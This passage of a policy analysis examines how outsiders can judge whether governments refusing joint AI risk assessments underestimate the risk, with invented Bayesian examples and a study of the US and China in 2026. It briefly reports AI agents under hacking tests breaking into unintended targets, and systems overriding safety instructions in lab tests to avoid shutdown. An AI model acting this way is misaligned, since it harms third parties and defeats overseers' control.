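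## How can unwillingness to take part be told apart from underestimating risk?

Outsiders can't tell from a refusal alone whether a government thinks the risk is small or thinks the disadvantages of joining are too great. Other evidence can help, but they first need a standard for judging the government's estimate of the risk.

### Judging an estimate by the evidence

A government underestimates a risk when its estimate is lower than the available evidence supports, so later events are a poor guide to whether it did. Suppose the evidence supports a 10% chance of disaster and a government puts it at zero. Nine times out of ten there will be no disaster and the government will seem to have been right, although it underestimated the risk. A government that said 10% would not have underestimated the risk, even if the disaster happened.

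People judge by results, even though a reasonable judgement can turn out to be wrong. Jervis (2017) reviews the British inquiry into the Iraq war in *The mother of all post-mortems* and observes that few people would have noticed how overconfident the intelligence was if Iraq had turned out to have active weapons programmes. A passage from the book *Superforecasting*, quoted in *Superforecasting on Epistemic Bait and Switch*, describes the same mistake. People set out to ask whether a judgement was reasonable and end up answering the easier question of whether it was correct. The CIA's *Why Bad Things Happen* adds that critics who know the outcome tend to exaggerate how well they would have done.

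The evidence available to a state includes anything its officials could easily read, such as the International AI Safety Report, even if none of them has opened it. It also includes secret material the state holds, such as test results a company gave it before releasing a model, but not what other governments keep secret. Two states can therefore make the same estimate of the risk while only one underestimates it, because that one has seen worse test results.

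A government that avoids looking for evidence is harder to classify. It has little evidence for or against a low estimate of the risk, which mostly supports saying "we don't know".

An estimate can fairly be called too low if it falls below the range that careful people draw from the evidence. Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), cites a stricter rule from the economist John Harsanyi, that two fully rational people with the same information should agree on how likely an event is. Under that rule, when two experts who have read the same studies disagree, at least one is mistaken. This is too strict for AI. It requires people to start from the same assumptions, and Fearon finds it entirely plausible that analysts with the same facts will disagree because the world is complicated. For loss of control, where two officials could honestly arrive at 3% and 34%, the range is so wide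 that few low estimates are clearly too low. The range for AI-assisted hacking is a good deal narrower.

A government can also be too sure of a reasonable risk estimate. According to Hudson Institute's *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the American estimate of Iraq's weapons failed more in its certainty than in its content. A government that puts a risk at 1% but admits it could be 10% has good reason to want more evidence. If it is certain of the 1%, it will see a joint assessment as a waste of time.

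### The participation condition

A state's estimate of the risk is only one of the things that determine whether it joins. In a simple model, it joins if

p × r × L > C

Here p is the state's estimate of the chance of a disaster, r is the share of that risk it thinks joint assessment would remove, and L is the loss the disaster would cause. C is everything the state expects to lose by taking part. (In the earlier model of an AI race, C stood for the loss from a catastrophe, which is L here.) The left side is the expected loss the state thinks joining would prevent.

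Suppose L is 1,000 and r is 0.02. These numbers, like those in the other worked examples below, are invented for illustration.

| | Estimate (p) | Benefit (p × r × L) | Cost (C) | Joins? | Cost cut by two-thirds | Joins? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried state | 0.10 | 2 | 3 | No | 1 | Yes |
| Unworried state | 0.01 | 0.2 | 1 | No | 0.33 | No |

Both states decline at first, although one thinks a disaster is ten times as likely as the other does. At a cost of 3, a state would join only if it put the probability of disaster above 15%. We therefore can't infer a state's estimate of that probability, p, from its refusal alone. When both states' costs fall by two-thirds, only the state with the higher estimate joins.

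Economists face the same difficulty in interpreting any choice. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, notes that the same choice may be consistent with many combinations of preferences and expectations, and recommends asking people directly what probabilities they assign to outcomes. Asking governments would help too, if they had no reason to distort their answers.

A state may also refuse because it doubts r, the share of the risk that joint assessment removes. If the worried state faces a cost of 1 but thinks joint assessment removes only 0.5% of the risk, its benefit falls from 2 to 0.5 and it declines. Its officials may be very afraid of AI and still think panels of scientists achieve little.

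For a free rider, r must be the extra share of the risk that its own participation would remove. If a report will appear anyway and one more adviser would improve it only slightly, r might be 0.0005. The worried state's benefit is then 0.05, so even a small political embarrassment could keep it from taking part. The condition also leaves out rewards such as standing or influence over test methods, which may attract a state whose p is close to zero.

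Sprinz and Vaahtoranta (2002), in *National Self-interest*, use a similar idea to explain environmental agreements. They sort countries by how vulnerable they are to environmental damage and how much it would cost them to reduce pollution. They expect vulnerable countries with low costs to push for strict rules, and less vulnerable countries with high costs to resist them. These predictions largely held for the agreement on the ozone layer. For acid rain, only the countries expected to push for strict rules behaved as predicted. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta also describe a test of their approach on climate policy, in which 11 of 24 countries acted as predicted. Researchers can measure a country's exposure to rising seas or its energy needs, but the equivalent quantities for AI are much harder to measure, so predictions about AI will probably be no more accurate.

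### How weak is a refusal as evidence?

Suppose 90 of 100 states that underestimate the risk refuse to join an assessment, and so do 70 of 100 concerned states that don't underestimate it. Of the 160 refusals, 90, or 56%, come from states that underestimate the risk. An outsider who began with even odds that a state underestimates the risk would move only from 50% to 56% after seeing it refuse.

Suppose that 30% of the underestimating states and 80% of the concerned ones have a serious domestic testing programme, whether or not they refuse. Among the states that refuse, 27 underestimating states and 56 concerned ones would then have such a programme. If an outsider finds that a refusing state has one, the chance that the state underestimates the risk drops to about 33%.

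Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, a refusal favors one explanation only to the extent that it is more likely under that explanation than under the other. Refusal is nearly as common among states concerned about AI risk as among other states, so it barely changes the odds. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, a chapter of Heuer's *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a book first written for CIA analysts, compares such evidence to a high temperature, which shows that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness.

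The outsider's starting point often matters more than the refusal:

| Chance of underestimation at the start | After a refusal | After also finding a testing programme |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 24% | 11% |
| 50% | 56% | 33% |
| 80% | 84% | 66% |

Two people can see a government refuse to take part but test models at home, apply the same rule to that evidence, and still disagree about whether it underestimates the risk. Someone who already distrusted the government may still think it probably does, while someone who trusted it from the start will be nearly certain it doesn't.

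A state that dislikes international bodies in general may refuse six times for that one reason, in which case the last five refusals add almost no evidence of underestimation beyond the first. If the six refusals were independent pieces of evidence, they would raise the chance of underestimation from 50% to 82%.

The example also leaves out states whose low estimate of the risk is defensible. They would refuse about as often as states that underestimate the risk, and would probably spend as little on testing. An outsider can't distinguish the two groups by their behaviour, and has to compare each state's estimate with the evidence it had.

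### Costly action at home

A state that fears AI can be expected to take precautions even when it won't work with others. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta expect this in environmental policy, where a very vulnerable country outside a treaty still has some reason to do what the treaty requires. So the first test is whether a state commits money, skilled staff or political capital to addressing the danger at home.

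As Fearon explains, an action is informative only if a state with less resolve might not want to take it, which rules out gestures that are easy for any state. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies this idea to AI and counts large investments in test facilities as sunk costs, which a state pays from the start. Other commitments, such as continuing to verify what AI systems do, cost more later. Delaying a profitable model from one of a government's own companies is probably stronger evidence of resolve than building a laboratory, because the delay angers powerful people.

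A government may have a laboratory that tests AI models without being worried about the risk, since a government that wants to use AI for hacking also needs to measure how well models hack. Company spending can also be a poor guide to a government's view, because it reflects what the company thinks, and CSET warns that companies' motives may diverge from those of their home governments.

A state that appears to have no testing programme may be hiding one, which weakens the evidence that it underestimates the risk. With the numbers above, finding no programme would raise the chance of underestimation from 50% to 78% if every programme were visible, but only to 59% if states hid half of them. A poor country may also have no programme because it has nobody to run one.

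### Use of other channels

The second test is whether the state looks for the same evidence elsewhere. It might exchange test results with an ally, let a foreign institute examine a model before release, or send officials to comment on a draft that it won't endorse. Any of these suggests that the state wants to know the risks, and that something about the multilateral assessment put it off.

Rivals sometimes open such channels. The United States set up a direct hotline with Moscow after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, as CSET notes. A state that feared an AI accident could want a similar line to its main rival while staying out of every scientific panel.

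But talking requires little of a state, which can use a channel to watch a competitor or argue against regulation. An arrangement to share intelligence about hackers is little evidence of whether the government worries that AI could escape human control. Contacts between scientists or companies may continue without the government's encouragement, in which case they are no evidence of what it believes. The most serious exchanges may also be secret, so their apparent absence is weak evidence of indifference.

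### Variation across forums

A single refusal doesn't show why a state declined, but its responses to a series of offers can narrow down the reasons. A state that joins unless its main rival takes part probably fears losing its lead or its secrets. A state that turns down every offer, including those that would require almost nothing of it, is more likely to think that the risk is small or that assessment is useless.

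An outsider with good measures of cost could put upper and lower limits on p, the state's estimate. If the assessment is worth 20 × p to the state, as in the table, then a refusal at a cost of 3 means p is at most 15%, and accepting another offer at a cost of 1 means p is above 5%.

In practice nobody knows the costs that precisely. The second limit also disappears if the state joined for standing or influence. Real offers differ in several ways, such as the host, the wording and the other guests, so it is often unclear which difference mattered. If a new government took office between two offers, the state's different responses may reflect the change of politicians rather than the type of forum.

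### Response to changed terms

If a state says it objects to a particular term, other states can change the term and see whether that state joins. This is the closest thing to an experiment, and it separates the worried states in the table from the unworried ones. In its dispute over bird flu samples, Indonesia named conditions that others could meet, which is what a sincere objection can look like. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that countries in the ozone negotiations became more willing to accept demanding policies as the cost of reducing pollution fell.

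A state that still refuses may expect others to break their promise, in which case the offer has not really improved its terms. Jervis notes that before the Iraq war, the United States and Britain did little to assure Saddam Hussein that he would survive if he disarmed.

The change may also make the assessment less useful. Suppose that leaving out all tests involving weapons lowers the worried state's cost from 3 to 1, but also cuts r from 0.02 to 0.005. The state's benefit is then 0.5, less than its cost of 1, so it declines again. An outsider who saw only the lower cost would wrongly conclude that the objection was an excuse.

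Joining doesn't always show that a state takes the risk seriously either, even when taking part demands a lot from it. Sprinz and Vaahtoranta found that some countries favoured stricter environmental rules because they had pollution-control technology to sell.

### Response to new incidents

A government that follows the evidence should raise its estimate of a risk when new evidence shows the risk is greater. West Germany did this in the early 1980s, when it changed its policy on acid rain after Germans learned how badly their forests had suffered. A state that changes nothing after a serious AI incident may not be following the evidence.

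A state can raise its estimate of the risk and still not join an assessment. Suppose an incident doubles both states' estimates. The worried state's estimate rises to 0.20 and its benefit from 2 to 4, which exceeds the original cost of 3, so it joins. The unworried state's estimate rises to 0.02, but its benefit is only 0.4 against a cost of 1, so it stays out. An outsider should therefore also look for smaller changes, such as a larger testing budget or new questions to companies.

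An incident can also give a state more reason not to take part. If one of the state's own companies caused the incident, the government has more to hide and be embarrassed about.

A government that does not react to an incident at all may simply have expected it, and so learned little from it and had no reason to change course. Observers can also read too much into a reaction, because a worried public can make ministers announce new measures that they privately think are pointless.

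Jervis describes officials who failed to revise an estimate, though theirs was too high. In the last month before the Iraq war, Saddam finally cooperated with the inspectors, who found no weapons programmes. Neither British nor American intelligence reassessed its estimate. From his study of the American side, Jervis concludes that officers had realised the war would happen whatever they wrote, and had mostly stopped doing serious and unbiased work. He thinks this may also be true of the British but doesn't claim to know. An estimate may therefore stay the same only because the government has already decided what to do.

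### Agreement between internal and public assessments

Internal documents are the most direct evidence of what a state believes. If officials write privately that a risk is serious while ministers dismiss it in public, the state is hiding its concern. If the private papers also dismiss the risk, an outsider can check that judgment against the evidence they cite.

Comparing private documents with public statements can also show whether a government misrepresented how soon it expected a danger. The Iraq documents show that London and Washington did not expect Saddam to give weapons to terrorists soon, although both worried about it in the long run. Jervis concludes that leaders misled the public about when the danger might arrive, though they did believe there was one. A government could do the reverse with AI, publicly calling the technology safe because it privately expects the danger to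 be five years away.

Governments release such papers late, if at all, and people who leak them choose which ones to leak. Officials aren't always candid in private documents, because they may be trying to win an argument with another ministry or please a minister. Private conversations with foreigners are even less reliable. In the months before the war, the British ambassador to France advised London not to take anything the French said at face value, even in private.

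Outsiders can also find more contradictions in open societies. Jervis was struck by how little the inquiry into the war revealed that scholars didn't already know. An outsider who applies this test to a democracy and a closed state may catch only the democracy contradicting itself, even if the closed state misleads more often.

### When interest bends the estimate

The tests assume that a state first estimates the risk and then weighs it against the drawbacks of taking part. But people often judge evidence partly by what they would like to be true, which is called motivated reasoning, and a government with a booming AI industry would like the risks to be small. Shepherd Express' *Why Intelligence Fails* quotes Jervis on two American intelligence failures, in which people's "expectations and needs" strongly influenced what they saw in the evidence.

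Leaders also have a reason to accept a reassuring answer. The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence* describes Jervis's account of presidents struggling to lead confidently in an ambiguous world. A leader will find it hard to rally support for an AI boom while telling voters there is a 10% chance of disaster.

A high cost of joining can lead a state to underestimate the risk, in which case unwillingness and underestimation both explain its refusal. Suppose the evidence supports a risk estimate p of 0.10, which makes the benefit of joining 2, and the cost is 3. A clear-headed state declines. A second state with the same evidence and cost also declines, but its officials persuade themselves that p is 0.01 because that makes the decision easier to live with. If the cost later falls to 1, the first state joins, but the second stays out because its officials now think the benefit is only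 0.2.

Offering a state better terms could reveal that its reluctance to join has biased its risk estimate, but only if the estimate stays biased after the offer. If officials become more worried once joining is less burdensome, the state will join and look as if it had been concerned all along. Comparing its internal and public assessments would not help much, because a government that has deceived itself will give the same estimate in both.

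Not every bad estimate has a motive behind it. The Hudson Institute reports Jervis's view that the intelligence agencies' picture of Saddam was wrong but much more plausible than the alternatives. Outsiders also have motives, and someone who dislikes a government or campaigns for AI regulation will find it easy to believe that the government is fooling itself.

### Whose estimate is it?

A state's ministries, agencies, legislature and leader may disagree about how large the risk is. Jervis found that views on Iraq differed more within the British and American governments than between people at the same level in the two countries. The foreign minister and the secretary of state held similar views, as did the two leaders and the two security bureaucracies.

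A science ministry might put the risk at 10% while the president puts it at 1%, and neither would hold the average estimate of 5.5%. If the ministry runs a testing institute and the president refuses to join a panel, the institute suggests that the state is concerned and the refusal is weak evidence either way, yet the president's estimate decides what happens next.

Negotiators who are willing to accept an agreement sometimes can't get their country to join it. The United States never joined the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, and Hovi, Sprinz and Bang interviewed 26 participants and observers about why. One explanation they considered is that the delegations at Kyoto thought the Senate was bluffing when it set conditions for such a treaty. An outsider who judged the American negotiators by their country's failure to join could easily have misread their view of climate change.

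Roussel and colleagues admit that their model of the AI race treats each country as a single actor, although the ruling party in the United States is also trying to win the next election. If the United States refuses to take part in a risk assessment, the refusal may have more to do with the election than with AI.

It helps to identify which body each piece of evidence comes from and who decided to decline, because a state can underestimate a risk that its own experts recognize. If a country's leader ignores experts who have strong evidence of a danger, the state has underestimated the risk in the sense that matters for its decisions, since the evidence was available to it.

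### Reasons to misstate what a state knows

Asking governments for their risk estimates may not reveal what they believe, because they have reason to lie. Fearon explains why statements that governments lose nothing by making often fail to convey information, even when both sides want to avoid a disaster. If a listener treats a country better after one announcement than after another, every country will make the announcement that earns the better treatment, whatever it knows, and the listener will learn nothing from it.

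Even a true warning can fail for this reason. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders had expected "some blustering" from St Petersburg, so the warning had little effect. A state can be more convincing if it takes a step that a bluffing state might not take, but in a military crisis such a step may create a risk of the war that both sides want to avoid.

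Fearon was writing about war, but governments also have reasons to misstate the dangers of AI, such as hiding how capable their models are or persuading a rival to slow down. Their statements are more useful when the governments deal with each other repeatedly and have reputations to lose.

A state may withhold evidence of a risk because sharing it would give away an advantage. Before the war of 1904, Japanese military leaders thought they had an even chance of beating Russia, while the Russians were almost certain that they would win. Japan might have lost its advantage by explaining how it planned to win. A government that has seen an unreleased model do something alarming is in a similar position. Its evidence of danger is also evidence of what the model can do, so the state with the best reason to worry may be among those that say the least.

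### Testing one risk at a time

A state can judge one risk well and another badly. A good programme for measuring whether models help people build biological weapons shows that somebody in the government takes that risk seriously. The same government may still misjudge the chance of losing control of AI, and the programme may produce no evidence about it.

A gap like this can change a decision. Suppose the evidence supports a 5% chance of disaster from misuse and another 5% from loss of control. For simplicity, assume the two never happen together, with L at 1,000 and r at 0.02 for both. A joint assessment covering both risks is worth 2. A government that accepts the first figure but puts loss of control at 0.1% values the assessment at 1.02. If joining costs 1.5, it declines, although its own evidence justifies joining. An outsider who looked only at the government's excellent work on biological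 weapons would class it as a concerned state with high costs.

The remedy is to apply the six tests separately to each risk. The results will probably be more conclusive for hacking than for loss of control, where there are fewer incidents for states to react to and less agreement about what to measure.

*Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* advises analysts to look for evidence against each explanation, because facts that fit a favourite theory usually fit the others too. It also warns them not to rule out deception just because they see no sign of it, since a competent deceiver would leave few signs. Both are easier if the outsider decides in advance what would count against each explanation. The claim that a state underestimates a particular risk should seem less likely if the state spends heavily on addressing that risk, or if its decision-makers' private estimate of the risk is well above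 the public one. The claim that the state is worried but deterred by the drawbacks of joining should seem less likely if it still stays out after other states remove those drawbacks, keep the assessment useful and make their promise believable.

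## What do these tests show about the United States and China?

The United States probably takes AI-assisted hacking seriously but still stays out of most multilateral assessment. It probably underestimates the risk of losing control of AI, but the evidence for this is much weaker. China is harder to judge because it has mostly joined efforts that require little of it, which a government unworried about AI risks could also have joined.

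The table applies the six tests to each state, separately for misuse (mainly hacking and weapons) and loss of control. The verdicts concern the people who decide whether the state takes part, since its experts may see things differently. The percentages are subjective estimates.

| Test | US: misuse | US: loss of control | China: misuse | China: loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Costly action at home | Clear concern | Little sign of concern | Some concern | Little sign of concern |
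| Use of other channels | Concern | Slight concern | Slight concern | Slight concern |
| Variation across forums | Prefers bilateral talks | Prefers bilateral talks | Avoids outside scrutiny | Avoids outside scrutiny |
| Response to changed terms | No fair trial yet | No fair trial yet | Weak trial, slight concern | Weak trial, slight concern |
| Response to incidents | Concern, mostly before July | Mixed | Unclear | Unclear |
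| Internal and public views | No internal papers | No internal papers | No internal papers | No internal papers |
| **Verdict** | Takes it seriously | Underestimates it | Takes it seriously | Can't tell |
| **Confidence** | Fairly high (80%) | Low (60%) | Low (60%) | Even odds |

### American precautions at home

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", on 2 June 2026. According to Tanner and colleagues, it creates a classified process for deciding which systems are "covered frontier models". Developers can volunteer to give the federal government up to 30 days of access to a model before release. The order expressly rules out compulsory licences, permits and clearance. It also directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and operators of critical infrastructure can coordinate efforts to find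 and fix software flaws.

The order doesn't directly mention testing. The only reason it gives for examining a model during the 30 days is to decide whether the model is covered. Officials can hardly decide that without learning something about the model's abilities, but the order doesn't specify what else they should look for. The choice of agencies suggests an interest in hacking, since the Treasury shares the lead with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

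CAISI's May 2026 agreements with three developers have a clearer purpose, which is to evaluate models before release. CAISI already had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from 2024. It is unclear whether access under the executive order will support these evaluations or remain separate. If it remains separate, the agencies that run the classified process may never ask the government's own specialists at CAISI to test the model.

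The US government has put staff time into assessing AI risks. In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that federal agencies had been examining AI models for more than five months, according to Yeni Şafak's *US balances AI innovation and safety in tech race with China*. The Treasury began discussing AI risks with large financial institutions in March, and it shares what it learns through a clearinghouse called Project Gold Eagle.

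The June directive held back American products, unlike anything described above, by making Anthropic disable two models worldwide. The Commerce Department issued it three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and it barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using them. *UN panel warns no guarantee AI stays under human control* (Abdulla, 2026) explains that the order followed a report that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use the model to help find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic disputed the report. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after the company added safeguards and worked with federal agencies. OpenAI also limited its latest model to approved partners at the government's request.

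An unworried government would have less reason to order a leading company's newest products cut off for 18 days. Using the invented numbers from earlier, an outsider who starts with even odds would conclude that a state that refuses to take part but tests models at home has a 33% chance of underestimating the risk. Suppose that 40% of concerned states would also issue such an order, but only 10% of states that underestimate the risk would. The chance of underestimation then falls to about 11%.

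### Danger or foreign access?

The order may also have been an attempt to keep a powerful tool under American control. It applied to foreigners, although an American criminal could have exploited the same weakness. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the review was meant to "strengthen America's leadership in AI". If 25% of underestimating states would issue such an order for national advantage, the chance of underestimation falls to just under 24% rather than 11%.

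Other countries reacted mainly with concern about an American "kill switch", the power to cut off their access, according to *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*. The paper, from Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance, draws on a workshop held while the models were still off. Many middle powers and emerging economies regard large cross-border dangers, such as cyberattacks and rogue AI agents, as remote or less urgent than their dependence on foreign technology. Their reaction is better evidence of their own fears than of Washington's motive. It also means that a precaution against a dangerous model did little to persuade other governments that such models are dangerous.

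The two readings are compatible, because a government may fear a hacking tool most when foreigners have it. On either reading, US officials think the tool is powerful. The order can't show whether they worry about harm that starts with Americans, or with no human at all.

Some evidence suggests that the United States is not very worried about misuse. Bessent told the same House committee that big AI laboratories must not capture their regulators, and called for more open models. According to the UN Panel, developers can do almost nothing to limit misuse of a model they have released openly. A government very worried about hacking might therefore be expected to hesitate before calling for more of these models. But Bessent may think that open models are too far behind the most advanced ones to matter, or that competition is worth the risk.

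Evidence of precautions against loss of control is even scarcer. On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum on AI that lists "assurance" and "accountability" among its four aims, but it orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. A government that feared losing control of AI might welcome suppliers that insisted on limits, or it might think that elected officials should set them.

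### Talks with China

The United States has declined multilateral offers while holding talks with China, its main rival. The two countries were discussing AI by 14 May 2026, when Trump was in Beijing. AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* reports Bessent's plan for a protocol to keep criminals, terrorists and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said China wanted to talk because the United States was ahead, and he didn't think there would be talks if China led. He also wanted to apply "US best practices, US values" and then spread them to the rest of the world.

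Bessent proposed an alert system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the proposal left out chip export controls and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted. Five days later, after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a channel for reporting incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", whose next exchange would take place by November.

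The two governments had apparently agreed to have a channel before they had agreed how it would work. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that the announcement left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, reports that on 3 October the United States was still preparing to propose an emergency notification system.

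Kratsios also warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The United States had already asked the G20, a group of large economies, not to govern AI.

On 10 November, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two countries "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he also wanted them to share practices for keeping human judgement in command of the technology. He said they should guard against shared risks and avoid misunderstandings, without illusions about their differences.

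This would bring the United States closer to joint assessment with China than one would expect from its record with its allies, since its institute did not take part in the Network's latest joint test. It would still be a modest step. Bessent spoke of exchanging practices, not models or results, and the two countries can discuss how to test a model without revealing any scores. Bucknall and colleagues consider shared procedures one of the easier kinds of cooperation between rivals.

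### What did Shenzhen produce?

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, not specifically for AI. The account doesn't mention joint tests, an exchange of testing methods or the incident channel.

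VOA points out that the agreement on human involvement in major military operations, which Bessent described the next day, doesn't appear in any written statement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would check compliance. The two governments would have to decide what makes an operation "major" and how much a person must do to count as involved. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, warned that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations, so a human could be involved without deciding very much.

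Trump made a broader announcement the same day, saying that AI might be "too super" and that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the governments would negotiate them. He had been reluctant to add guardrails as recently as September, so this was a change in what he was willing to say.

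In the next round of talks, held in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, officials discussed agricultural products and market access (News, *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade*, 2026). Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

The bilateral talks therefore show that the American government wants some contact with China about AI risks, but they aren't evidence that it wants a shared estimate of those risks. In terms of the participation condition, talking to China alone removes several things Washington says it dislikes, such as a UN body and an expert panel that it can't overrule. It may also offer a large benefit, because the two countries have about 90% of the computing power in the world's largest AI clusters. A state that was worried about AI risks but put off by the UN could well choose bilateral talks, and so could an unworried state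 that wanted a goodwill announcement for a summit.

The talks are not a fair trial of changed terms either, because they impose fewer burdens than the UN Panel but have not produced an assessment. A better trial would be an offer that met Washington's stated objections and still led to shared findings, such as a joint test by a small group of allies that kept the sensitive results secret. The Network comes close to this, but it is hard to know what terms would bring the American institute back to the Network's joint tests.

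### Did the July break-ins change American policy?

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed a break-in. OpenAI traced it to its own agents, which were being tested on hacking. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. These incidents are evidence about misuse, because they involved skilled hacking, and about loss of control, because the testers had not intended those targets.

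If the break-ins made American leaders more worried, their behaviour should have changed afterwards.

| | Before the disclosures | After them |
|---|---|---|
| Multilateral efforts | Gave up its seat on the Report's panel; voted against the UN Panel's members; sent an adviser to Geneva | Did not sign the September call or the Paris Call |
| Talks with China | Discussed guardrails and a protocol against misuse | Agreed to a dialogue and an incident channel; promised "joint guardrails" |
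| Action at home | Made testing agreements; issued the executive order and the access order | Signed a voluntary accord with companies that provides for independent audits |

The United States continued to refuse to take part in the multilateral forums it disliked, so the break-ins did not change its position on them. Its bilateral and domestic work did expand, but both had started before the break-ins. An outsider who compared only June with September could easily conclude that the break-ins caused a policy that was already several months old.

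Anthropic's Mythos model is a better explanation for the earlier work. By May it had exposed serious weaknesses in widely used software, and officials feared that criminals or terrorists would use it to disrupt the financial system. Bessent expected similar jumps in ability from Google and OpenAI. The Treasury was working with the 11 largest banks to fix their vulnerabilities, and planned to do the same with smaller ones. This is what a government would do if it had raised its estimate of the threat from AI-assisted hacking. That higher estimate also explains why the July attack changed less, since officials who already expected models to be capable of such attacks would have learned little from it.

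The talks did change after July, however. The protocol discussed in May was about people misusing AI, whereas the September channel was for incidents, which could include an AI agent acting on its own. That change fits a government that had learned from the break-ins. But the two sides have not yet defined an "incident", so the channel might cover an agent that escapes its developer's control, or it might cover only an attack by a foreign criminal.

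The administration's October decision to let American companies resume giving UK AISI early access to their models also came after the break-ins. It is evidence of renewed interest in outside testing, although it only restored access the administration had blocked.

### Does the president underestimate loss of control?

The UN Panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, two weeks before the first disclosure. It found "no scientific guarantees that AI agents will not violate instructions", and noted that some systems had overridden their safety instructions in laboratory tests to avoid being shut down. Trump could have known about both the report and the break-ins when he called the idea of AI taking over a hoax on 14 September.

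If he meant it literally, he was underestimating the risk. Careful people disagree widely about loss of control, and an estimate of a few per cent is defensible. But an estimate of almost zero requires strong evidence that it can't happen, and nobody has produced any. The American government may also have seen more than the public has, through its testing agreements and examination of models, and any evidence of danger it holds would make a very low estimate harder to defend.

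He probably did not mean it literally, since he was defending a booming industry before an election. By 20 November, after the election, he was saying that AI might be "too super". He may have been responding to outages in American computer systems, which had become a political problem by then and had led him to replace the White House cyber director.

If states hide half of their testing programmes, then with the invented numbers, a state that refuses to take part and has no visible programme has a 65% chance of underestimating the risk. That figure is probably about right as a starting point for the United States on loss of control. Trump's September remarks raise it and his November remarks lower it. The president may be less worried than his officials, but his judgement decides whether the country joins.

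The sixth test would help most here, but it is the one test outsiders can't carry out. The process for designating frontier models is classified, and no public minutes record what advisers told Trump about the break-ins. Bessent, Kratsios and Trump differ in their public statements, but those differences don't reveal what any of them believes in private.

A more favourable reading is that the administration thinks panels of scientists achieve little and that only Washington and Beijing can do anything about loss of control. Those views are consistent with turning down the UN, keeping its tests secret and talking to China. They fit less well with calling the danger a hoax, though politicians sometimes make statements that are hard to square with their own policies.

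### Chinese rules at home

China has backed the shared reports, and its domestic rules require more of developers than the American order does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services took effect in August 2023. They require companies to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities if a service offered to the public could influence opinion or mobilise people. The six-month delay to Baidu's chatbot, far longer than the 30 days in the American order, suggests that such checks can cause long delays. China was trying to catch up at the time.

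But the rules are poor evidence of concern about hacking or loss of control. They require AI output to uphold "core socialist values", and a government that worried only about political speech could have written much the same rules. They also exempt systems that a company develops but does not offer to the public, so a model might escape its developer's control in a laboratory before the assessment applied to it.

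The Chinese framework that does discuss loss of control is voluntary, possibly because its drafters didn't know what to require. Regulators can check a chatbot's answers for forbidden opinions, but nobody yet has a reliable test for whether a future system would escape. The framework's voluntary status is therefore weak evidence that Beijing doesn't fear loss of control.

Bessent takes a harsher view of Chinese precautions. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he claims that attackers are using "dangerous" Chinese models. If he is right, Chinese regulators are either failing to prevent this misuse or not trying very hard to. But he gave this as a reason for American companies to stay ahead in AI, and attackers use American models too.

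China's military plans are hard to reconcile with Xi's statements about human control. Liao told VOA that the Chinese armed forces want AI to speed up military decisions so that they can act before their adversaries. Commanders who must decide faster have less time to question what the AI recommends. The American armed forces face the same temptation, which is why Liao supports the understanding between Trump and Xi.

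### Does China's support cost it anything?

China can support the shared scientific reports without revealing anything about its models. It may even benefit from the dialogue with the United States. The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the largest AI clusters and China about 15%, so most alarming incidents involving frontier models will probably occur in American laboratories. If both sides use the incident channel honestly, China should receive more warnings than it sends. Even a Chinese government that did not fear AI might want such a channel just to learn what American models can do.

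Beijing has treated the AI talks as part of a relationship that it had many other reasons to protect, rather than as a separate safety project. China's commerce ministry says that the first dialogue on AI took place within the September trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Those negotiations also covered tariffs and two new councils for trade and investment. In Xinhua's account of Shenzhen, Xi's remarks on AI take up one sentence, after trade, drugs, illegal migration and online fraud.

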